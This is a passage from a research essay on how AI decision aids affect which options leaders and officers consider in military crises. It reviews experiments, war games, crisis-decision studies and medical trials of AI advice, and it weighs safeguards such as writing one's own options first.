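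Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. The public group took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey, and cadets are decades younger than the people who advise presidents.

Neither experiment measured which options participants considered. Participants could always see both possible answers, so no option could be left out. Kahn and colleagues also note that their design could not test whether people miss what software fails to flag. That is the kind of automation bias closest to overlooking an option that an AI left off its list.

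### Approving strikes and rating systems

Military personnel were even less inclined to defer to software in the more realistic experiments reported in *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The researchers built a replica of an AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion," a reluctance to rely on software, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

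In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes an experiment in which participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

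The result is evidence against the fear that officers will approve any AI recommendation. Press reports that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds on each target from the Lavender system encouraged that fear, but Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong. However, people in an experiment may take more care than they would during a long war, when they are tired and have hundreds of targets to review.

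This experiment also measured approval or rejection, in this case of a strike that someone else had proposed. It did not measure whether participants thought of alternatives such as watching the target, waiting for civilians to leave or doing nothing. Explaining in more detail why the software chose a target could help participants judge the strike without bringing any of these alternatives to mind.

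Even skeptical officers may spend most of their time on strikes if software proposes enough of them. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 a day. At that rate, officers who rejected nine out of ten of the AI's proposals would consider more than 18,000 options a year, nearly all of them strikes, and would still approve more than 1,800.

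In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology, and rated how much they trusted the technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions to estimate how much each one affected the officers' trust.

Officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted manually controlled systems less than those with shared control. Trust fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia used the same technology made no clear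 difference to trust.

The preference for shared control suggests that senior officers would be open to decision aids, which leave the choice to a person. But the survey measured stated trust, not which options officers considered or whether they would follow advice. Its descriptions also focused more on strikes, platforms and casualties than on software that advises on whether to fight. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who doubt this should test scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

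### Hesitation in simulated crises

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University has come closer to testing crisis decisions. For the article *Bolts from the blue*, Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, according to the university's Wilder School. Some participants faced the crisis without AI, others had it as a decision aid, and in a third version the AI had authority to make decisions itself.

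When the AI was in charge of several aspects of the crisis, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI. Whyte's research note *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025) reports a similar pattern among national security decision-makers across the United States. They became wary of going too far when they saw AI shaping important events, but not when it was absent or gave limited help to human analysts. The size of the effect varied with their level of training.

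The Wilder School also describes simulations in which emergency management and national security professionals faced cyberattacks. Participants hesitated more and doubted their own abilities more when AI ran the entire attack than when human hackers did, with or without AI's help. Caution toward an enemy's AI may have little to do with how people treat advice from their own AI.

For decision aids, the important comparison is between no AI and AI as support, and Whyte found little difference between the two. This is mildly reassuring, since an aid that badly disrupted people's judgment would probably have changed how confident they felt or how much information they wanted. But hesitation and requests for intelligence don't show which options people considered. Two groups could be equally hesitant while one discussed only air strikes and the other discussed strikes, talks and a blockade. Matching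 how people behave in a crisis without AI is also a low standard, as Kennedy's first day in October 1962 showed.

Hesitation can widen or narrow a group's options. Kennedy's advisers needed several days to build support for the blockade, and a group that pauses to ask for more intelligence might gain similar time. But a group that waited too long in 1962 would have lost the chance to bomb the missiles before they were ready to fire. More intelligence may also improve the group's assessment without giving it new responses to consider.

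Whyte concludes that giving leaders more exposure to AI will not solve the problem by itself, because new technology creates uncertainty about what it can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. The West Point results give more reason for optimism about training, but a cadet who learns to judge an adviser's accuracy has dealt with only the first of these uncertainties.

### The Carnegie exercise on Taiwan

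*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise in which experts discussed AI advice as a group. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, asked specialists in technology and the region around Taiwan to respond to an imaginary Chinese blockade of the island. It offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain their likely consequences.

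The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with the views of the human experts at the table. The group treated the AI as one more adviser and, as with any other, needed to gain confidence in it. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down, although commanders often expect it to speed them up.

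The exercise had no comparison group without the assistant, and the published account does not give the number of options considered. Technology specialists may also be unusually quick to question an AI. A president with an hour to decide may not ask how the software works, especially if the staff has used it for years.

The experts' questions might not have uncovered a missing option either. Asking why an AI recommends escorting merchant ships may reveal a bad assumption about Chinese submarines, but someone has to ask about alternatives to find out that the AI left out a private offer to Beijing.

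### Whether a group repairs the loss

Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that AI could weaken groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too early. It could offer unusual ideas, argue against the favored plan and check that the group has considered the main alternatives. But they also warn that members who think the AI knows best may converge on its view and stop listening to the experts in the room. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

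A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether advisers speak up. Suppose an AI's list of options omits a blockade, and a leader discusses the list with five advisers. Each adviser may think of a blockade, but those who do may not mention it. The calculation assumes that the advisers think and speak independently.

| | Chance that each adviser thinks of it | Chance that an adviser who thinks of it speaks | Chance that the leader hears of it |
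|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 50% | 80% | 92% |
| Aid, advisers speak freely | 20% | 80% | 58% |
| Aid, advisers hesitate to contradict it | 20% | 40% | 34% |
| Aid asks them to look for gaps | 70% | 80% | 98% |

A group can make up for much of what its members overlook. When an aid makes each adviser less likely to think of the blockade, the leader still hears of it 58% of the time if everyone speaks freely. But the aid lowers the leader's chance of hearing of it by 34 percentage points, slightly more than the 30 points by which it lowers each adviser's chance of thinking of it. The drop is much larger if advisers hesitate to contradict the software.

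The calculation also overstates how well groups do, because it assumes that advisers think independently, which is unlikely when they all read the same list. If the list made all five overlook the blockade on the same occasions, the leader would hear of it only about 20% of the time. The chatbot experiments suggest that shared software makes people's ideas more alike, at least for stories and toys. Gettys's experiments showed that even without AI, groups fail to use some of their members' knowledge.

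Leaders may also hear of an option without considering it. In 1962 the blockade got a proper discussion only after Llewellyn Thompson backed it. If an AI's recommendation carries as much authority as Kissinger's would, it may take an adviser with Thompson's standing to get another option discussed.

Authority could also come from the organization that owns the software. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the departments with the most money to build the most capable systems, which would probably give the Pentagon more influence than the State Department. In a meeting, advisers might see ten military plans with detailed estimates of their consequences, next to a diplomatic proposal that one official wrote without AI. They might all think of diplomacy and still treat it as the less serious option.

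Kahn and colleagues also warn that a standard operating procedure could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, so that even people with good judgment would pass on bad advice. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. The aircraft experiments could not test it because participants worked alone and were free to ignore the adviser.

So far, the evidence on groups consists of one expert exercise, older experiments without AI and the history of earlier crises. It gives good reason to think that a group's habits matter as much as the software, but it cannot show whether groups that use AI usually consider more options or fewer.

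### Why the count is still missing

In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (August 2025) called for experimental war games that compare decisions made with and without AI support. These games use simpler rules than traditional war games, so researchers can run them dozens or hundreds of times. Rautenbach, who is mainly concerned with nuclear risk, argued that much of what people claim to know about AI in such crises rests on theory and historical analogy.

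Several war games have some of the parts needed to test this question. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on games from 2023 in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security handled a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, with six each for diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. The organizers varied what players knew about the rival's AI and found no significant difference in the kinds of response players chose.

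The players did not receive AI advice, so the games could not test its effect. The fixed menu would have been a problem even with AI advice, because players could not add their own responses. A menu with six diplomatic options may also remind players of diplomacy when an ordinary briefing would not.

Other games used AI as a player rather than an adviser. *Human vs. Machine* compared 107 national security experts with language models that played the same roles in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. This comparison can show how people and models differ, but not how people decide with a model's help. In the George Mason exercise described in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defense attachés played against an AI adversary.

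In May 2025, the US Army War College gave planners an AI tool called Donovan in a weeklong classified war game. The college's report, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, focuses on the tool's limits. Donovan could not calculate, so it guessed when asked how long a troop movement would take, and it could not reason about geography. These faults can also affect which options planners consider, since a wrong travel time can make a workable plan look impossible, but the report does not compare the plans with those of a team without the tool.

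Until someone runs the missing experiment, identification tasks and surveys can answer only part of the question. They are most useful for judging how strongly a recommendation influences people who can see the alternatives. The results from the cadets and the Israeli personnel give reason to doubt that officers in that position will simply follow the software's recommendations.

These experiments are much less useful for judging what happens when an option is missing. The aircraft task has only two answers, so a person who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. A leader who rejects an AI's plan for an air strike still has to find something better, and may just take the next plan on the list. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. The same caution applies to encouraging results, since officers who are hard to fool about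 an aircraft may be no better than anyone else at noticing that a list of options leaves out a blockade.

The experiments on advice also told participants when it came from an AI. In a headquarters, an AI's summary may pass through two or three people before an officer presents it as the staff's assessment. Leaders who distrust algorithms will not know to question the summary if they do not know that an algorithm selected the facts. The Israeli results suggest that they might even accept the same intelligence more readily when it seems to come from a person.

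## Whether considering more options leads to better decisions

An AI aid that leaves good options off a list harms leaders only if considering those options would have led to better decisions. People who make urgent decisions for a living often consider only one option and do well, although management textbooks assume that considering more would help and usually advise comparing several.

### Procedures and outcomes in international crises

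The best-known evidence that careful procedure leads to better outcomes comes from Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*. They examined how American presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War, and checked each for seven symptoms of poor decision-making that Janis and the psychologist Leon Mann had proposed ten years earlier. Two of the symptoms are surveying too few options and never reconsidering those rejected early on. Others include ignoring the risks of the favored plan and searching poorly for information. Outside experts rated how each crisis affected America's vital interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to turn out worse on both measures.

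This result concerns the total number of symptoms, so it can't show how much overlooking options mattered. A group that overlooks options may also ignore risks and bad news, and any of these could have caused the poor outcomes. The sample is also small. With 19 cases, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.78.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, found serious problems in the research after reexamining the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases. Welch argued that Herek and colleagues had relied on sources that new evidence showed to be incomplete. Historians were just gaining access to transcripts of ExComm's meetings. Welch also questioned the study's conclusions and the criteria behind them. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S.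 Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

A dispute about one case could not by itself overturn a pattern across 19. But if the sources were inadequate for the best documented crisis, they may be worse for the other 18. People who write memoirs and histories also know how the crisis ended, and may describe a success as the product of careful deliberation. Researchers who rely on these accounts could then find fewer symptoms of poor procedure in the successes, even if the procedures were no better than in the failures.

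In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) took a similar approach to 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, with 21 foreign policy experts rating the outcomes. How groups were structured and how they processed information were both related to how well the decisions turned out, while stress and time limits mattered very little. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke, although the researchers again judged procedure from published case studies.

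A short list of options may also accompany a bad outcome without causing it. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) re-examined the original 19 crises and linked errors in handling information to five conditions, including closed-mindedness and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership. A closed-minded leader may consider few options and also mishandle the crisis in other ways.

### Business decisions with one option or several

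Companies make far more decisions than governments face crises, so researchers have more cases to compare. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) traced 356 decisions in American and Canadian organizations by interviewing the people involved. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20% of cases. Those decisions succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. If about 70 of the decisions involved several options, the 95% confidence interval for that 14-point difference is about 2 to 26 points.

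One of the failures Nutt describes shows the danger of considering only one option. An air-conditioning manufacturer accepted another firm's idea for a solar heat pump and spent eight years trying to develop one part of it. The chief executive never looked for a design without that part, or for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently.

Managers who used several sources also tended to do better than those who used one, though some of the groups were very small.

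| How managers found a solution | Decisions | Still in full use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Copied one organization | 25 | 59% |
| Combined the practices of several | 21 | 78% |
| Searched the market once | 34 | 51% |
| Searched it repeatedly, learning each time | 9 | 100% |

Nutt's main test of success was whether the organization put a decision to use and kept using it for two years. A merger counted as a success if the companies completed it. Nutt gives two reasons for developing several options. Managers can combine the best features of each, and they can use the comparison to show the merits of the option they prefer. The second practice could raise success on this test by making people more willing to adopt a decision, without making the decision any better. A staff that presents its favorite plan alongside two bad ones would benefit in the same way.

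Gemünden and Hauschildt (1985), in *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions*, studied 83 decisions that one company's managers made over a year and a half. Eight years later, the same managers rated the decisions as very good, satisfactory or poor. According to nishio, in *Quantity of choices and quality of decision making*, the odds of a "very good" rating were 16.7 times higher with three options than with two. Odds can make a difference look larger than it is. For example, if 5% of the two-option decisions had been very good, odds 16.7 times higher would mean that 47% of the three-option decisions were, which is about nine times the share.

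The business writer Chip Heath described what appears to be the same research to McKinsey Quarterly, but with a sixfold difference between one alternative and two. The two accounts may count alternatives differently, since a yes-or-no decision on a single proposal involves one alternative if rejection does not count as an option, and two if it does. The managers were also judging their own decisions, and may have judged those they had worked hardest on more favorably.

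### Why the correlation could mislead

Easier problems may allow both more options and better results. Suppose 80% of easy decisions and 40% of hard ones succeed, however many options people consider. If three-quarters of the decisions with several options are easy, compared with two-fifths of those with one option, then 70% of the decisions with several options will succeed and 56% of those with one. These percentages match Nutt's figures, even though the extra options have no effect in this example.

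Simple comparisons could also understate the benefit of considering more options, if people develop more options when a problem is hard. *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity*, which covers 317 strategic decisions, uses the number of alternatives as one measure of a decision's complexity. This may have happened at the company Gemünden and Hauschildt studied, where the only four decisions with four options were all highly complex and turned out worse than those with three.

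None of this research measured coverage, which matters more than number for the case against AI aids.

### Commanders who consider one option

*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes people who seldom compare options. Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders about emergencies they had recently handled. The commanders said they had recognized what kind of fire it was and known the usual response. If they had time, they imagined carrying it out. When they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan or turned to the next most typical response. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making.

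In one case, a commander saw a fire in the laundry chute of an apartment building and sent crews to put it out from the floors above. They reported that it had already spread past them, and smoke was now coming from under the roof. The commander immediately gave up on saving the building and ordered a search for the people inside. The crews got everyone out, but the building was gutted.

City fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience made 80% of 156 decisions by recognition, without consciously comparing options. Some of those decisions were trivial. In a second sample, Klein's team counted only the harder decisions, and the share was 58% for experts and 46% for novices. It was 42% for cadets in their first ten days of training to lead tank platoons. These figures measure how common the method is, not how well it works. They also depend partly on people's memories of their own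 thinking, and Klein concedes that no one can prove the commanders weren't comparing options unconsciously.

*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) reports two experiments that measured the quality of plans. Planners using the Swedish army's traditional method develop several courses of action and compare them, while those using Thunholm's method develop one, test it in a simulated battle and fix its faults. Planners using the new method were significantly faster. Their plans were on average as good as the traditional ones in the first experiment and better in the second.

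This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because it compares methods under controlled conditions. But Thunholm invented the winning method. He also found that 90% of participants committed to a course of action earlier than the model prescribed. If planners using the traditional method had already picked a favorite, they drafted the other options partly as a formality, and the experiments are weaker evidence of what happens when people seriously consider several options.

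Wallin writes in *Rethinking military planning* that the Swedish armed forces use Thunholm's method mostly at lower tactical levels. A battalion commander usually receives a mission and works out how to accomplish it, whereas a president has to decide what the mission is.

### When recognition can be trusted

People can rely on recognition if they have practiced often on similar problems and found out quickly whether they were right. Fire commanders meet both conditions because they attend many fires and can usually see within minutes whether the water is working.

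Leaders in a nuclear crisis meet neither condition. Most leaders never face such a crisis, and those who do seldom face a second. The feedback is also misleading, because a reckless threat may succeed when the other side happens to be cautious, and the leader may then conclude that threats work. War games provide practice, but their feedback depends on the designers' assumptions about how an enemy would react.

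Klein warns that inexperienced people who rely on recognition may not think of a workable option first, and that recognition can lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception" when officers try to anticipate the worst an enemy might do. He also finds that people compare options more when the information is abstract, when groups disagree and when they must justify the choice, all of which are normal in cabinet meetings.

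One of Klein's own examples shows the danger of not comparing options. In 1973 a lost airliner from Libya flew over the Sinai, which Israel then occupied. It seemed about to land, then turned and flew west. The Israeli general in charge could not imagine an innocent pilot doing this, concluded that the flight was hostile and ordered fighters to force it down. More than 100 people died. Klein writes that even in retrospect it is hard to specify a better decision strategy. But the aircraft was already leaving, and if the general had compared forcing it down with letting it go, he would have had to ask what harm letting it go could do.

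Some people in a nuclear crisis have relevant practice. A destroyer captain may have stopped many ships, and Llewellyn Thompson had dealt with Khrushchev in person. Their first ideas on those subjects deserve more trust than a president's first idea about the crisis as a whole. Kennedy's first idea in October 1962 was an air strike, and he later said that he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to decide in the first 24 hours.

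### How many options are worth the time

Even if extra options help, each one takes time to assess. A simple model shows this tradeoff. Suppose the options vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and a group picks the one it judges best. The group divides its time equally among the options, so when there are more of them, it spends less time on each and judges them less accurately. In the model, the variance of the error equals the number of options divided by the hours available. The table shows how much better the chosen option is, on average, than one picked without comparison.

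| Options compared | With perfect judgment | With four hours | With one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

Most of the benefit of considering more options comes from the second and third. With an hour to decide, a group that compares 20 options does slightly worse than one that compares three. An aid that cuts a list from 20 options to five could therefore improve the decision, if it kept the best ones. An aid that cuts the list from three to one would do much more harm.

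The model assumes that the options vary in quality independently of one another. If they are variations on one plan, with qualities correlated at 0.9, even perfect judgment yields only about a third of the gain in the second column. The model also assumes that the first option is no better than the rest, which underrates the first option of an experienced fire commander but may be about right for a leader facing something new.

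Time pressure can also stop people from using the information they have. In 74 simulated sessions with senior Israeli Air Force commanders, complete information usually improved performance, but field commanders did no better with it when time was short.

Stress can lead people to decide before they have considered all their options, even without a deadline. In one experiment, 101 students worked on decision problems with no time limit, some of them under stress. The stressed students more often answered before looking at all the alternatives, and they looked at them less systematically. It made no difference whether they could control the source of the stress. How students went through the alternatives was also related to whether they solved the problem. So even with a complete list of options, a frightened leader may choose one before reading the rest.

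Outside the laboratory, the effect of stress is less clear. In *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, Tait (1986) surveyed executives from 263 manufacturers to test the theory that people search best under moderate stress. Only one of four measures, the number of alternatives considered, fitted the theory, and only weakly. Similarly, Schafer and Crichlow found that stress mattered little in foreign policy. Government staff who keep searching may protect leaders from some of the effects, or case histories may be a poor record of how frightened people were.

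### Faster planning and the hours left to deliberate

AI can give leaders more time to discuss their options, but an opponent's AI can also shorten the deadline. Suppose a government has 48 hours to respond and its staff needs 40 of them to prepare plans, which leaves eight for discussion. If AI cuts the preparation to four hours, leaders have 44 hours for discussion. But if the opponent's software lets it attack within six hours, leaders have only two, fewer than before either side used AI.

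In the example of the suspect Chinese ship, the deadline depends mostly on the ship's speed, which faster planning does not change. If software finishes the boarding plan on Monday and the ship arrives on Thursday, the leader gains three days to ask for an inspection or look for better evidence. In a missile crisis, however, each side's deadline depends partly on how fast it thinks the other can strike.

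In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) expects leaders to lose the hours they have to decide. He argues that AI is reducing the strategist John Boyd's combat cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA) to prediction and action, with systems that act as soon as their confidence in a forecast passes a set threshold. He accepts that such speed helps against rapid threats, but warns that opposing algorithms could set off a runaway crisis. His forecast is about automated responses, whereas a decision aid leaves the choice to a person. That person can still wait, though waiting becomes harder to defend if the other side has automated its response.

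Commanders such as General Reed expect AI to help them have better discussions sooner, and the experts in the Carnegie exercise spent time questioning their imaginary assistant. No one appears to have measured how leaders use the hours that planning software saves. Leaders could use that time to consider alternatives, refine the plan they already favor, or act earlier.

Older research gives some reason to doubt that groups will use decision aids well when time is short. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, individuals with an aid assessed the situation more accurately, which affected the quality of their decisions. The aid also influenced which course of action groups chose, but not because they understood the situation better. Groups with the aid tended to recommend risky courses of action that were unlikely to succeed.

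## Ways of using AI that keep options open

An aid can improve individuals' assessments and still lead a group to a risky plan, so how leaders use AI may matter as much as its accuracy. Some proposals aim to add options that nobody has thought of or that software has filtered out. Others aim to help the group fairly consider the options it already has.

### Writing a list before seeing the AI's

The easiest proposal to carry out is for leaders and advisers to write down their own options before they see the AI's. Seeing a list makes it harder to think of options that aren't on it, so writing first would preserve the ideas most likely to be lost.

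The evidence comes from studies in which people chose between options rather than listing options themselves. Yan's trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better when they had made their own judgment first. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews experiments on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see a recommendation, for example by having them answer first. This slightly reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations, but their overall performance did not improve significantly, and participants liked these methods least.

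Deciding before seeing an AI recommendation may also make people less likely to accept it, whether or not it is right, according to evidence cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a separate experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the recommendation first. Leaders might avoid some of this resistance by listing options without ranking them, since a list commits them to less than an answer does.

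Private lists preserve the ideas people would have had anyway, but don't add any they would have missed. They are more useful when several people write them, since separate lists worked better than discussion in Gettys's experiment.

### Using several models or teams

Pooling works when people miss different things. A leader could also pool separate lists from several AI models or several planning teams. If each source has a 40% chance of including a blockade, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three independent sources will include it. AI models often resemble one another, so adding more of them would probably raise the chance by less.

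Giving each source a different question may broaden the options more than adding sources. McNamara arrived at the blockade by asking how Kennedy could keep a public promise, rather than how he could destroy the missiles. One team could look for ways to stop the suspect Chinese ship, another for ways to find out what it carries, and a third for ways to make the cargo harmless if it lands. No one appears to have tested this in a crisis exercise. Someone also has to merge the teams' lists, and a hurried staff officer may mistake an unusual option for a duplicate or an error and drop it.

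### Showing what the software left out

Talbert wants software to show alternatives even if that makes it slower. A training exercise shows why discarded material can be worth keeping. Talbert played for the enemy side, which used AI to watch a hotel's cameras. A member of the other team left by a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the system gave that camera a low priority. When another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognized the person's walk.

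The analyst could correct the mistake because the footage still existed and there was a reason to look at it. A record of rejected options might help a planning staff in the same way, especially if it gave the reason for each rejection. In 1962, an entry such as "Limited strike: rejected because the missiles are mobile" might have led someone to ask how mobile they were.

But software can only show rejected options that it generated. GPT-4 apparently never proposed naval escorts in the Taiwan exercise, so a record of its rejected options would not have included them. Such a record could also run to hundreds of entries and go unread. Showing one rejected option of each kind would be more practical, though the software might group the options badly.

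Talbert also proposes three safeguards for decisions to strike:

- The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorizes the attack. Small units could use a short break or a second check instead.
- The system should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment.
- The decision-maker should explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now. If the reason can't be put plainly, authorization pauses.

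Challenging a target should also be as easy as approving it. Talbert expects approval to become the default if it takes one click and a challenge takes five.

Talbert concedes that separating the roles takes more people and more time. Some safeguards would have to be relaxed in missile defense, where seconds matter. People under pressure will find ways around the safeguards, and the written reason could become a formality. Talbert argues that no software will protect commanders' judgment if they lose out for using it.

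The essay does not test any of the safeguards. The second may be too weak because the analyst still sees the recommendation before judging, so hiding the score removes only one of two possible anchors. The third is to ask whether a strike is justified, but a strike can be justified even when a better option is missing. Requiring a sentence on why the strike is better than the best alternative would at least make someone name an alternative.

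### A sepsis trial of one recommendation or several

An obvious remedy for a single, possibly wrong recommendation is to have the software offer several options. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* tested this with physicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians had to decide how much fluid to give, whether to remove some, and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure.

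For each patient, the AI found 100 similar past cases, compared death rates under 12 treatment plans and recommended the plan with the lowest rate. The researchers first checked it against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared when the plausible treatments differed widely, which is when doctors had the most reason to want help.

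The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, with AI advice on all but one. Physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments per case. Five specialists who had not seen the AI's advice had already rated every treatment, and one to four treatments per case counted as optimal. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one format of advice.

| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the AI |
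|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format differed significantly from unaided choice. Physicians with a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than those who saw options to consider, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore does not prove that one recommendation is better than several, though it is evidence against the assumption that several must be safer.

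Physicians with a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. The share who chose exactly the recommended plan rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and this rise did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the advice was good, physicians chose neighboring plans, one step away in either fluid or drugs, less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they tended to choose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%), though this difference was not statistically significant. With poor advice, neighboring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

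Physicians who saw several options were less selective about which advice they followed. The listed plans rose from 29.7% of choices without AI to 57.2% with it when the advice was good, and from 1.8% to 17.8% when it was poor. Advice about which options to avoid caused a different error. When the AI warned against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

The researchers suggest that a simple recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the patient, while longer lists drew their attention to the AI. Some physicians' comments support this, such as "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." But only seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, five of them in the single-recommendation group.

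The paper does not settle whether any format narrowed the range of treatments physicians chose. As a group, unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, but there is no matching figure for the three formats. The researchers have released the individual responses, so others could calculate it, but they would need to compare equal numbers of physicians because larger groups usually choose a wider range of treatments.

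A recommendation may lead people to an option the software cannot offer. None of the AI's 12 plans was conditional, such as giving some fluid and adding a drug only if the patient did not respond. Yet in one case, physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a conditional plan more often than unaided physicians did, by 24 percentage points. This is a single comparison, and the difference may be due to chance. Kennedy's reworked blockade plan was also conditional, with bombing held in reserve.

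### How far the sepsis results apply to political crises

Participants could see every option throughout, as in the aircraft experiments, so the trial tested how they weighed options but did not test whether they noticed missing ones.

Physicians could also adapt bad advice easily because the treatments formed a grid. If they thought the AI recommended too much fluid, they could choose the next amount down. Air force planners could similarly adjust the number of aircraft in a strike, but they could not arrive at a private offer to remove missiles from Turkey by making small adjustments to an air strike.

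About 92% of the physicians had at least five years' experience in intensive care, so they had probably treated many similar patients. They also decided alone, in a median of 106 seconds per case. A president may have days to decide and many advisers, but no comparable experience of nuclear crises. The results therefore apply better to officers working out the details of a familiar operation than to leaders deciding whether to begin one.

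Asking an AI aid for several suggestions may not widen the options leaders consider. If the aid misunderstands the crisis, its second and third suggestions may share the same error, and seeing them together may make each seem more reasonable.

### Recommendations in medical emergencies

Mastrianni and colleagues tested advice under stricter time limits. They asked 35 surgeons and other medical staff from six American hospital systems to judge 12 simulated cases of injured children. For each case, participants listened to a report of about 90 seconds and then had 30 seconds to finish deciding which urgent treatments the child needed. The analysis covered two of these treatments, blood transfusion and brain surgery.

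In some cases, participants had no AI support. In others, a display summarized the information as it arrived. In the rest, the display also recommended for or against each treatment at the end. The researchers controlled the display themselves and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support. The summary alone did not produce a significant improvement. But the two kinds of support did not differ significantly, so we can't conclude from this study that the recommendation made the difference. Some final answers were given before any recommendation could appear, when the two displays were still the same. Of these, 64% were correct in the recommendation cases and 55% in the summary-only cases. At least part of that gap probably has a cause other than the recommendation, such as chance.

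In about a third of the decisions, the recommendation came too late to matter because participants had already answered and moved on. When a correct recommendation arrived after someone had entered a wrong answer, the person changed it in only 15 of 66 cases. Wrong recommendations did little damage because participants also rarely changed correct answers, abandoning only two of 31.

Leaders who want to think first and consult the AI afterwards may ignore a good option it adds if they wait until they have chosen. The best time to consult it is probably after they have written down their options but before anyone has defended a favorite.

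Participants worried less about the summaries than about the recommendations, and one surgical resident thought summaries should be "pretty objective." Another participant pointed out that a summary could emphasize the wrong information. Mastrianni and colleagues therefore suggest that displays show what is missing. They also propose that AI estimate how likely a further test is to change its recommendation, how long the test will take and how the patient's condition may change in the meantime.

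A crisis aid could do the same for intelligence. It might report that photographs due tomorrow morning have a good chance of showing whether the Chinese ship carries nuclear components, and that the ship will still be two days from port. This would make waiting a specific option with a drawback and an end date. The medical study did not test this idea, and such estimates would be harder to make for an opponent who is hiding something.

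### Evidence for and against people's own options

Miller proposes a larger change, called "evaluative AI", and explains it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to decide and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it, as many times as you like, without choosing for you. Most decision aids resemble Bluster. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. However, people often say they want advice that makes them think and then dislike the effort.

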